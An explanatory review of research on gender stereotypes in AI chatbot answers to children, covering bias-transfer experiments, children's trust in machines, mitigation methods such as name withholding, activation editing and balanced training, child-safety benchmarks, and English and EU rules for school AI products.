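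Users of the neutral model recommended male-dominated jobs to about 60% of the women and about 60% of the men. Such a job counts as a match only for a man, so the low rate of matches doesn't mean that these users recommended a balanced mix of jobs. Some of the labels are also odd. "Politician", for example, counts as female-dominated because the researchers matched it to managers of social and community services, 74% of whom are women.

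### What the students noticed

None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions. They rated its influence on the career they recommended at 3.5 out of 5, slightly below the neutral group's 3.7. The bias would have been harder to notice because each student saw only one profile and had nothing to compare it with.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can internalise stereotypes in this way without knowing it. But they measured only what the students wrote, and a student who edited a plan the model had drafted could produce the same result without changing their own views. The students were also adults writing about a stranger, so the study doesn't show whether a 13-year-old girl would apply a model's advice to herself.

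The most important limitation is that the researchers told the model to be biased. When the model wrote plans by itself, the biased prompt cut the share of agentic sentences about women roughly in half. Ordinary chatbots show much smaller differences. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, daughters got about 8% fewer agency words than sons.

In the experiment, changing the prompt from neutral to biased widened the gap by 0.324 in the model's own plans and by 0.210 in the students' plans. By this rough measure, the students passed on about two-thirds of the added bias. If they passed on the same share of a difference as small as the one in the bedtime stories, few readers would notice it.

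### Why two other studies found less transfer

In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) studied 231 people who wrote reviews of business plans in German. Some had no AI help, some got suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and a university class used an older kind of writing tool. The researchers measured how much more often each word appeared near male words than near female ones. The average score was close to zero in every group and did not differ reliably between people who got suggestions from a language model and those who had no help.

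This result is weak evidence about what happens when a chatbot is biased, because the suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. The online participants all reviewed the same plan, for a ski instruction business, which gave them little reason to write about gender. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. The most useful finding is that a model's hidden associations don't necessarily reach the user. The GPT-2 model's internal numbers linked male names with careers and female names with family, but its suggestions showed no such pattern.

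Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, did use biased suggestions. They asked 414 adults to complete short stories on a phone. Most saw up to three suggestions for the next word, and the rest saw none. For each story, the model favoured either stereotyped or counter-stereotyped characters. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
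|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

The ratios rose with stereotyped suggestions, but none of the changes in how often people wrote male or female characters was statistically significant. Hossain and colleagues cite this study as evidence that biased suggestions increase stereotyped content, which is a stronger claim than its results support. People already wrote nearly 15 male presidents for every female one, so the model had little room to increase the imbalance. The group without suggestions also had only 74 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

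Counter-stereotyped suggestions had a larger effect, but male characters still outnumbered female ones. People rejected many of the suggestions to make a character female. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if 26% of suggestions made the detective's partner a woman, only about 18% of the stories would have a female partner. Users seem to judge a model's suggestions by their own expectations.

A model therefore seems to pass on more bias when its output differs more from what the person would have written anyway. If so, a model that implied boys are better at maths could change children's writing more than one that implied boys are better at engineering, because children already hold stronger stereotypes about engineering.

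### From what people write to what they believe

The best evidence that biased writing assistants change people's opinions comes from political topics. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people across two experiments write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some used an assistant that completed their sentences with arguments for one side. Afterwards, everyone rated their position from 1 to 5.

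People who used a biased autocomplete assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who didn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This was true even of people who accepted none of its suggestions, so copying can't fully explain the shift. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Warning people that the assistant could make mistakes, as ChatGPT does under its answers, did little to prevent the shift.

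*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write alone search their memories for ideas, but when an assistant offers ideas first, writers tend to evaluate and elaborate on those instead. A child who asks for ideas before starting an assignment, as many teenagers do, may do the same. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the political study, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

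Gender stereotypes may not shift as much. Many people have never thought hard about standardised testing, another topic in the study, so a good argument may move them easily. Baumler and Daumé point out that stereotypes are often harder to change than ordinary opinions. The attitude changes in the political experiments may also have faded later.

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) addresses the question more directly. In the study, 672 American adults evaluated two equally qualified applicants, Jennifer and John, for a job as a financial analyst. An AI assistant suggested phrases as they wrote. The phrases for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically feminine or stereotypically masculine.

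Participants given the feminine phrases used about five more warmth words in an evaluation of roughly 166 words. They then rated Jennifer as warmer and friendlier than participants given neutral phrases did, but as less technically skilled, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. However, participants could see their evaluations while giving these ratings, so some may have just reread what they had written.

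The phrases had less effect on decisions. Participants chose Jennifer for the job 39.7% of the time with feminine phrases and 41.5% with neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feminine phrases didn't widen the pay gap either. Participants offered her $671 less than John, compared with $984 less with neutral phrases. With masculine phrases, the gap was $356 and no longer statistically significant, but fewer people said they would enjoy working with her. A few suggested words may therefore change how people describe and rate someone without changing the decisions they make.

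*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found, in four experiments with 782 adults, that stereotyped character descriptions from GPT-3.5 made first impressions more stereotyped than they had been without AI. Counter-stereotyped descriptions could reverse the bias, but their influence spread less well.

### When a chatbot states the stereotype outright

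Children are more likely to ask a chatbot a question than to have it suggest words as they write. The closest study in adults is *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, which reports four experiments with 2,774 Americans. Participants read a chatbot's response containing a stereotype about gender and maths. Politically conservative women rated the stereotype as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. The researchers found no such effect in conservative men or liberal women, but the chatbot indirectly influenced liberal women when it stated a different stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe.

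In an experiment with 990 people, *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025) found that even a trivial lifelike feature, an animation that made the chatbot appear to be typing, increased women's belief that men outperform them in maths. These experiments compared more and less humanlike chatbots, so they show that presentation matters, but not how much the answer itself changed anyone's mind.

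The results also suggest that people are most open to stereotypes that fit what they already think. That seems to conflict with the idea that a model has the most influence when it departs from a user's views. Both could be true if people are influenced most by claims that are new enough to change their views but familiar enough to believe. In that case, the children most at risk would be those who have heard a stereotype but haven't decided whether to believe it.

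### Whether children believe machines

Children seem to defer to machines more readily than adults do. Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, used a classic test of peer pressure in which people say which of several lines matches another in length. Children aged seven to nine got 87% right alone. Their score fell to 75% when three small robots sat with them and gave the same wrong answers on some rounds. About three-quarters of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults didn't conform to the robots.

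Later research has mostly fit this pattern. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of how students respond to a robot's wrong answer in maths, notes that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted doing so in many studies.

However, text on a phone is very different from three robots in a room. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, which works through the wish to fit in, from informational influence, which works through the belief that someone else knows better. A child who agrees with three robots about a line may only want to avoid standing out, but a child alone with a chatbot has little reason to worry about that and may well assume that it knows more than she does. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* cites research in which humans had a stronger normative influence, while computers, robots and humans had about equal informational influence.

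Even adults can defer to a machine they think is competent. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. The AI was biased, but the researchers had told them only that it had been trained for the task.

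Surveys suggest that many children are willing to take a chatbot's advice. In its 2025 survey, Internet Matters found that 40% of British children who use chatbots had no concerns about following advice from a chatbot, and another 36% were unsure whether to be concerned. Among children the charity considers vulnerable, such as those with special educational needs, 50% had no concerns.

Children who have no concerns about a chatbot's advice may still not follow it, and children's accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong. In *Who will you imitate?*, schoolchildren played an imitation game in groups with a small robot that sometimes made odd movements. Afterwards, they said they had copied these movements more than the video showed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right. Children surveyed about chatbots may also give the answer they think is expected,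 which could lead them to overstate either their trust or their caution.

### Why catching mistakes offers little protection

Children trust some sources more than others. In a typical experiment, a young child hears one speaker name familiar objects correctly and another call a ball a shoe. The two speakers then give different names for an unfamiliar object. By age four, most children go with the speaker who was right before. *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping* (Song-Nichols and Young, 2020) cites research by Brink and Wellman, which found that young children's trust in robots also depends on how accurate the robots seem.

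A child who catches a chatbot getting the capital of Australia wrong may check its next answer. But a list of careers that leaves out engineering contains no error for her to catch, and neither does a story in which all the scientists are men. If the chatbot has also explained fractions correctly all term, she has more reason to trust the list.

### What children learned from cartoon robots

The study by Song-Nichols and Young comes closest to testing whether children pick up gender stereotypes from AI. They showed 45 children aged six to eight a 90-second cartoon about three female robots that were supposedly about to go on sale. One group saw a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with hobbies such as knitting. The other saw a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, with hobbies such as fixing cars. Before and after the cartoon, the children answered 36 questions about whether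 only men, only women or both should do various jobs and activities.

Stereotyped answers rose from 46% to 52% among children who saw the traditional robots and fell from 46% to 41% among those who saw the other robots. Each change was about two answers out of 36. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers left out the jobs and hobbies in the cartoons, so the children seem to have generalised from a few robots to what men and women should do.

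Short stories can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 336 children aged 6 to 11, those who heard stories linking maths with girls showed weaker automatic associations between maths and boys than those who heard stories linking maths with boys.

The cartoon study was small and measured the effect right after the video. Song-Nichols and Young point out that the children didn't interact with a robot, and that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect. The questions were also about what people in general should do, not what the children themselves wanted to do.

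Song-Nichols and Young cite other experiments that suggest robots can affect how children behave. Children who played with a robot that acted as if ability could grow later tried harder at a difficult task. Those who played with a more creative robot did better at a creative game. These robots were in the same room as the children, so a chatbot on a homework screen could have less influence.

### An experiment that still needs doing

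No published experiment appears to have measured what children believe after reading stereotyped chatbot answers, although a small or recent one could have gone unnoticed. Existing studies test language models on adults, or robots and stories on children. Testing language models on children would mainly require careful design, because Master and colleagues have already shown how to test a stereotype on children without attaching it to a real subject.

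A first experiment could use a similar approach, with children aged 9 to 12 asking a chatbot about two invented activities. The answers would differ in what they implied about the child's own gender. Boys would take part under the same conditions as girls, since stereotypes can discourage them too.

| Version | What a girl would read about one activity | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing about gender | The baseline |
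| General claim | Girls are usually less interested in it | Whether children believe an explicit stereotype |
| Skewed examples | Every child in the examples is a boy | Whether they pick up an unstated one |
| Printed card | The same general claim, without a chatbot | Whether a chatbot has more influence than a page |

The researchers would write all the answers in advance, so that a live model couldn't add something worse. Afterwards, each child would say how much they wanted to try each activity, how good they expected to be at it and how much they thought other girls and boys would like it. They would then choose one activity to take home. Separate questions would show whether a child had only learned a stereotype about others or had also applied it to herself.

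Master and colleagues found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations in their second experiment, but a written answer might well have half as much influence as an adult in conversation. The usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting an effect gives:

16 ÷ 0.35² ≈ 131 children per group

The experiment would need about 1,050 children to test four versions and report results for girls and boys separately. Comparing the chatbot with the card reliably would probably require more children, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the effect of either.

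Parents would have to consent and children would have to agree, with the right to stop at any time. Right after the measurements, a researcher would explain that the claim was made up, let the child try both activities and ask the child to explain the correction back. The researchers should first run a small pilot and call each family a week later. If some children still believed the claim, the researchers should improve the correction or abandon the experiment.

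A second experiment could test real career advice without adding stereotypes to the chatbot's answers. Children would describe their interests to an ordinary chatbot and choose three of its suggestions to read about. For a random half, software would remove the child's name and gender before the request reached the model. The others would get the advice the product normally gives, so nobody would receive worse advice than they could get at home. Every child would leave with both lists of suggestions, one made with their name and gender and one without.

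The effect of ordinary advice could be small. If 20% of girls chose an engineering job after the usual advice and 25% after advice without the gender cue, the researchers would need about 1,100 girls in each group to detect the difference. A study of that size would be useful even if it found no difference, because it would put an upper limit on the likely size of the harm. The researchers could also have the chatbot make an obvious spelling mistake with some children before giving advice. If those children relied on its career list as much as the others did, teaching pupils to look out for errors would do little to protect them from stereotypes.

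## Which changes to the tools reduce stereotyped answers

The most obvious way to reduce stereotyped answers is to remove a child's name and gender before a request reaches the model, but this leaves many other clues to gender. Developers can also change the model's instructions, train it further, check its answers or have it ask what the child likes. Most of these methods have reduced bias in at least one test, though simple instructions have also failed or made bias worse.

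### What counts as an improvement

A reasonable standard is that, when a chatbot doesn't know a child's interests, changing the gender cue should not narrow the abilities, activities or careers it offers. Muthukumarana and colleagues applied a similar rule to bedtime stories, and it works equally well for career lists and maths exercises.

A researcher can test a chatbot with paired prompts by comparing how often its answers to girls and to boys mention each field, such as engineering or nursing. The chatbot passes if every gap is reliably smaller than a limit chosen in advance, such as 5 percentage points in either direction. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large gap. If about 30% of answers mention engineering, the margin of error for the gap is about 13 points with 100 answers per gender and about 3 points with 2,000.

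The test also needs many different questions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of user names, found that the gender gap in ChatGPT's "ECE" project ideas disappeared when the prompt was changed from "5" projects to "some" projects.

A stricter standard would require identical answers for everyone. Eloundou and colleagues give a simple argument for it, that nobody can reliably tell a person's gender from a name. The standard would also be easy to explain to parents. But they point out that some personalisation by group may help users on average, and a strict rule would forbid sensible differences, such as those in answers about puberty. It would also stop a chatbot from taking a girl's gender into account when she writes that she is the only girl in her robotics club.

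Another option is to make chatbots give deliberately counter-stereotyped answers, suggesting engineering more often to girls and nursing more often to boys. The argument for it is that children hear the usual stereotypes from many other sources, and equal treatment by a chatbot leaves those in place. But such a chatbot would still use gender to judge what a child needs, and a girl who would love to run a nursery would get suggestions tilted against it.

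The standard proposed here avoids both problems. It allows differences that don't narrow a child's options, and counter-stereotyped examples as long as both girls and boys see them. But a chatbot that suggested only teaching and nursing to every child would meet this standard, so developers also need to set a minimum range of suggestions.

### Withholding names and gender

A school product can delete the pupil's name and gender from each request, or never send them, so the model can't respond to those details. This is cheap and doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

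A child's writing may still reveal their gender. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess the gender of the writers of about 5,600 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. The model could also answer "uncertain", and it guessed a gender for only about 4% to 13% of the essays, depending on the topic, but 86% to 96% of those guesses were right. At those rates, it would correctly identify the gender of roughly 4 to 12 writers per 100 essays without names.

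Conversations probably reveal more about children than essays do, because children talk about their hobbies and friends. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal numbers, to detect which gender the model associated with the user. All three models tested inferred gender from stereotypical interests, sometimes even when the user had stated a different gender. For example, when a man discussed clothing design, one model classified him as a woman.

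A hobby such as ballet can act as a gender cue, just as a name can, because the model has learned to associate ballet with girls. The model doesn't have to work out the child's gender first, so deleting the word "girl" doesn't prevent stereotyped answers.

When a girl mentions ballet, a chatbot can usefully respond to her interest by recommending a film about dancers. But if it also gives her easier physics problems, it is using ballet as evidence about something unrelated. A good test would therefore add a mention of a stereotypical hobby to a request and check whether answers on other subjects change.

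Gender is harder to hide in a user's voice than in their name. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that process speech adapted their answers much more accurately to female speakers than to male ones. When the models had no information about the user's gender, they also tended to prefer the answer aimed at women. Withholding gender therefore gives everyone the same answer, but that answer isn't necessarily neutral.

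### Removing the signal inside the model

Since the model's internal numbers carry information about gender, researchers have tried to change them directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probe to push these numbers towards the gender the user had stated, which largely corrected the wrong inferences. That helps a boy who likes clothing design and doesn't want to be mistaken for a girl. But the model could still give him a stereotyped list of careers for boys, because the method only helps it identify his gender more accurately.

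Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the influence of gender instead. They gave small models pairs of conversations, one neutral and the other identical except for clues to the user's race, gender or age, and then asked for five film recommendations. They subtracted the model's internal numbers for the neutral conversation from those for the other to find the direction in which the clues had shifted them. Then they removed that direction from the model's calculations while it wrote its answer.

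In the best case, removing the gender signal reduced the share of films stereotypically associated with the user's gender by 17 percentage points in a Mistral model, or nearly one film in a list of five. Recommendations associated with race hardly changed. In a Llama model, removing the signal didn't reduce the share of gender-stereotyped films. Muthukumarana and colleagues also failed to change a Llama model's stories by swapping its record of the child's gender, though they swapped it at only one position in the request.

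Schools can't normally edit a commercial model in this way, and developers would have to do so with care. At full strength, the method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 2.8 points. Yan and colleagues also warn that removing information about age could stop a model from adapting its answers to children in useful ways. If the signals for gender and age overlap, removing gender information could have the same effect.

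### Telling the model to ignore gender

The system prompt is the easiest part of a school product to change, and it can have a large effect on how a model responds to children. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) told 13 models that they were answering a child aged 7 to 11. This raised the average child-safety score by 1.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with prompts with no hint that the user was a child.

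Telling a model the child's age seems to reduce bias less than it improves safety overall. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports results from KORA, another child-safety benchmark. Telling the models the child's age raised their overall scores by 26 points on average, but raised their scores for bias and societal harm by only 8. The models already did best in that category, so they had less room to improve.

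Instructions that address gender directly have had mixed results. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompts meant to reduce bias in hiring decisions, and neither did consistently better than the original prompt. Yan and colleagues compared their internal edit with an instruction to ignore demographics. In a Qwen model, the edit shifted film recommendations away from the gender clue 2.5 to 2.8 times as far as the instruction did. In one test of the Mistral model, the instruction shifted them slightly in the wrong direction.

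Such failures may happen because an instruction to ignore gender also brings up the subject. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that most models chose different pronouns when the prompt alluded to gender. The study wasn't about instructions to be fair, so this explanation still needs testing.

More detailed prompts can work better than simple ones. *DR.GAP* (2025) added worked reasoning to prompts that asked models to decide whom a pronoun referred to. This reduced bias by 33% to 61% on average, depending on the model, while simpler prompts had inconsistent effects and occasionally increased it. Unlike a child's question about careers, though, that task has a right answer. In the career-plan experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the gender gap was smaller when the AI had a neutral system prompt than when participants wrote without AI, but the difference could have been due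 to chance.

A developer might do better to describe the answer they want. A prompt could tell the model to suggest jobs from at least five fields, including some that need maths and some that involve caring for people. This instruction doesn't mention gender, and developers can check whether the model follows it with a simple count. The answers could still be stereotyped if the model always lists engineering last for girls or attaches a warning to it, so developers would also need to read some of them.

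### Training on balanced examples

Developers can also change a model's gender associations by training it further on text that treats women and men more equally. A simple method is to add a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, so that "the engineer finished her design" appears as often as "the engineer finished his design". Automatic swaps sometimes produce nonsense, such as a man who gives birth, so someone has to filter them.

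Bartl and Leavy trained three language models further on gender-inclusive text, and stereotyping fell overall in all three, according to *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025). The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much stereotyping would fall in a modern chatbot that advises children.

The evidence is stronger for training with ratings, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well. Eloundou and colleagues compared versions of OpenAI's models before and after this stage and found roughly 3 to 12 times less bias linked to users' names in the final versions. Before this training, one model answered the division problem "44:4" from a user called Melissa with a remark about adults and infants. The finished model told both Melissa and a user called Anthony that the answer was 11.

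Training appears to be the most powerful remedy for stereotyped answers, but only developers can use it on most commercial models. It also affects many kinds of answers at once, so it can improve some while introducing new distortions in others.

### Checking answers with a second model

A product can use a second model to check each answer for stereotypes, and block or rewrite it if necessary, before the child sees it. This should work best for explicit claims, such as "boys are naturally better at physics." Arif and colleagues trained a small model to score answers to children, and its scores exactly matched those of a much larger model for about 80% of the answers. Checking answers with a small model costs less, but a small model trained to copy a larger one will probably copy its mistakes too.

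Checkers can also be too strict. The AI testing company Giskard (2026) asked 23 models to rate how harmful various associations were. The ratings matched people's fairly well overall, but the models overestimated harm related to gender and underestimated harm related to attributes such as income and education. A checker that uses such a model might flag a harmless story about a girl who likes dolls. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) found that results differed significantly between automatic methods of measuring bias, even under similar conditions, so the choice of checker matters.

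The biggest problem with using a second model to check answers is that it normally receives only one answer at a time, so it would miss the difference between Emma's list of careers and Jack's. Generating another answer with the gender cue changed wouldn't solve this, because a single pair is weak evidence of stereotyping. A second model is therefore more useful for comparing thousands of pairs before a product's release than for checking each answer afterwards.

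### Asking what the child likes

A chatbot that doesn't know a child's interests can ask, "What do you enjoy doing, and what would you like to try?" The child can answer in a few words, and the answer is more informative than the child's gender. Gaba and colleagues interviewed 25 adult ChatGPT users about gender bias, and the participants' suggestions for improvement included having ChatGPT ask clarifying questions.

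Asking children what they like is better than having the model guess from earlier chats. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested how well leading models infer people's preferences from conversations that only hint at them. The models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted a stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against a stereotype. Guessing therefore works worst for children whose interests go against a stereotype, such as a girl who loves engines.

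Asking about a child's interests can also narrow the child's options. When Due and colleagues added a favourite subject to their prompt, all ten career suggestions were in that field. Children's interests also already reflect some stereotypes, so a girl who has never tried coding is unlikely to mention it. The chatbot should ask about several interests and add a few ideas from other fields, chosen in the same way for girls and boys.

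No published study seems to have measured how much this question reduces the gender gap in advice to children. It is still the best remedy to try first, because it is easy to add and would make the advice more useful even if the model had no gender bias. Developers can combine it with withholding names, but they should test the result with pairs of girls and boys who state the same interests.

### When a fix goes too far

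Overcorrection happens when a fix for one stereotype creates another distortion. The story models that made only 2% of their animals female may be an example, if their developers trained them to prefer neutral wording. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found a different pattern, in which models favour women.

The clearest evidence comes from models' decisions about job applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examined six models on three tasks and detected 22 gender biases, all in favour of female candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and also found an advantage for women. It found that alignment, the further training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, increased this advantage.

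Language models show a similar tendency when they give personal advice. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) gave four models 11,270 accounts of conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Changing someone's gender altered only a minority of verdicts, but those changes consistently favoured women. When the person asking was a woman, the odds that a model blamed her were 9% to 52% lower. When the other person was a woman, the odds that a model blamed the person asking were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high.

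The accounts came from a general forum rather than from children. But if the pattern holds for children's accounts, a boy who describes an argument with a girl may get more blame than he would for the same argument with another boy. Testing only for unfairness to girls would miss this.

A model can favour women and still stereotype them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the other person's gender affected the models' judgements of harm and the need for protection, which fits the stereotype that women are more vulnerable. In hiring, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that pay recommendations favoured men, so a model can recommend a woman over a man for a job but suggest paying her less.

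A model can write more female characters and still assign jobs by stereotype. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote more female than male characters across a range of jobs, whereas the older GPT-2 XL wrote male protagonists in 82% of its stories. Yet the newer models' ranking of jobs from most male to most female still matched human stereotypes. Masoudian and colleagues, however, found mostly male words in GPT-4o's simple children's stories. Whether a model writes too few or too many female characters therefore depends on the request, so applying the same correction to every request is likely to make some stories worse.

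The preference for women is better established than its cause. GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o differ in size, training text and later training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* treats overcorrection as an untested hypothesis and proposes comparing the same model before and after its safety training. The hiring study of 29 models supports overcorrection as the explanation, but it is unclear whether safety training affects advice to children in the same way.

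### Whether counter-stereotyped examples change choices

The case for showing children counter-stereotyped examples depends on whether the examples change more than what children say. The best evidence comes from a French trial in which 56 women with scientific careers visited high schools in the Paris region, reported in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards Stem?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023). According to an earlier version of the paper, each visit lasted an hour, the trial covered 20,000 pupils, and the researchers randomly chose which classes received a visit.

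The one-hour visits made pupils less likely to hold stereotyped views about scientific jobs and about gender differences in ability. They also made high-achieving girls in their last year more likely to enrol in selective, male-dominated STEM programmes. No experiment with a chatbot has shown an effect on real decisions like these.

However, the effects on choices were concentrated among those high-achieving girls, while stereotyped views became less common more generally. Many pupils may have changed their minds about women in science without wanting to study it themselves or having the grades for it. The girls whose choices changed were about to apply for university, so the trial provides little evidence about 10-year-olds.

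The most effective visitors improved pupils' view of scientific careers without emphasizing how few women work in them. The comparison covers only 56 women, who also differed in other ways, but it fits Master and colleagues' finding that girls lose interest in an activity after hearing that girls like it less. A chatbot should probably describe what an engineer called Amina did at work rather than say that girls can be engineers too. It could give boys the same example, since they would also learn what engineers do.

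A chatbot can't reproduce everything about a visit. The pupils met a woman who had made the choice herself, and they could ask her about it with their classmates. Researchers could test whether a written example has any of the same effect by randomly adding such examples to the science explanations in a school chatbot.

### What child-safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Since 2025, researchers have published several focused on children, including *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) and *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Another is KIDBench, by Arif and colleagues. KORA's *Risk taxonomy* describes the method behind the KORA scores.

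| Benchmark | Ages | Main focus | Coverage of stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 7–17 | Whether models respond safely to adversarial prompts | No comparison of girls and boys reported |
| Xing and colleagues | 0–18 | 1,283 prompts on risks such as emotional dependency and privacy | None of the 19 listed types of behaviour concerns gender stereotypes |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500 questions in ten categories, plus longer conversations | One category covers hate and bias, with published examples about countries, race and religion |
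| KORA | 7–17 | Simulated conversations on 26 risks | One risk is "Bias & Stereotyping", without specific mention of gender |

None of the four appears to test whether girls and boys get different answers to the same question. Xing and colleagues give a template for a question from a boy aged 7 to 12, but they don't describe repeating it for a girl.

KORA comes closest to measuring stereotyped answers, because its definition of bias includes subtle stereotypes and skewed representation. But it grades each conversation separately, so, like a second model that checks one answer at a time, it can miss differences between the answers girls and boys get. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, most of the 11 apps handled explicit bias well and did worse on less obvious dangers such as emotional attachment. An app could therefore score well on bias and still give girls and boys very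 different career advice.

Product reviews can fill some of the gap. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments* include bias and stereotypes among the criteria for products that young people use. These reviews cover the whole product, but they would need many repeated pairs of prompts to measure how answers differ by gender.

A method for building a proper benchmark already exists. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions* (2025) describes software that writes realistic open-ended questions and varies only the person's sex, race or religion. The software also records whether a model refuses to answer one group more often than another. KIDBench could add a girl's and a boy's version of each of its 500 questions, along with questions about careers, hobbies and schoolwork, where stereotypes are more likely to matter. Standard sentence-completion tests couldn't replace this method, because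 Lum and colleagues found that they barely predict bias in longer answers.

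## Rules, product standards and classroom practice

Rules about children's chatbots mostly cover sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence. General discrimination law also applies to AI, but none of the main rules in force in December 2026 clearly requires anyone to check whether a homework chatbot gives girls and boys the same help. For now, this depends on suppliers choosing to check and teachers knowing what to look for.

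### England's standards for school products

England's main text is the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated on 19 January 2026. The standards are mainly for companies that sell AI products to schools and colleges. These suppliers have to make sure their products meet the standards, even where only the developer of the underlying model can make the necessary changes. The department expects suppliers to test new versions with a "diverse and realistic range of potential users" before release.

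The department's product standards don't include one specifically on gender bias. They cover it only through other rules they list, such as the Equality Act 2010, which bans discrimination, and the data protection regulator's guidance on fairness in AI. Products must also block "harmful or inappropriate content", which might include an explicit claim that boys are naturally better at physics, but probably not a list of careers suggested to a girl that leaves out engineering. A supplier could test a product with hundreds of girls and boys without ever sending the same question under both a girl's name and a boy's name.

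Some of the standards might reduce gender differences, although the department wrote them for other reasons. It wants products to avoid flattery and "I-statements" such as "I think". Tan and colleagues found that "I" and "love" were typical of feedback to girls, so following this standard would remove some of the difference in tone. The department also wants products to always direct pupils who seem distressed to human help. A chatbot that did this would tell both a sad boy and a sad girl to talk to someone, whatever else it suggested. Products should also store what pupils type only if it helps their learning or the school needs it for monitoring, which would leave fewer stored gender cues.

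A chatbot that asks what a pupil enjoys before it suggests careers is a promising remedy, but the department's standard against drawing out personal disclosures could restrict it, because the question comes close to doing that. A question about favourite subjects in a careers lesson is probably acceptable, because the department allows prompts that serve a learning task.

The department sets no penalty for products that fall short, though it expects suppliers to have a formal complaints procedure. The education minister Bailey (2026), in *Schools*, told Parliament that developers "must meet" the safeguards in the standards, but the standards mostly describe what products "should" do. Suppliers publish their own assessments. Teachmate (2026), whose platform more than 380,000 educators use, published a table of how it meets each standard, and two of its executives had helped the department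 develop the standards. Urquhart, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, claims that the AI tools of Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials, go beyond what the standards require.

These declarations may well be accurate, but a school can't tell from them how a product treats girls and boys. Schools also have their own legal duty to consider discrimination when they make decisions, so they have good reason to ask for paired-prompt test results before they buy.

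### What the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is stricter, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Companies that provide them must detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the current legal text, lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests.

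Most of the chatbots that researchers have tested for gender bias would probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish marking that counts towards a pupil's final result from feedback that only helps the pupil improve. The table shows how this distinction applies to products described in the guidelines and in the Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of official examples.

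| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Marking tests that count towards a final grade | Correcting a learner's pronunciation |
| Writing end-of-unit reports that teachers use to decide grades | Giving feedback and adjusting the difficulty of exercises |
| Placing pupils in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | Recommending courses to students who describe their interests |

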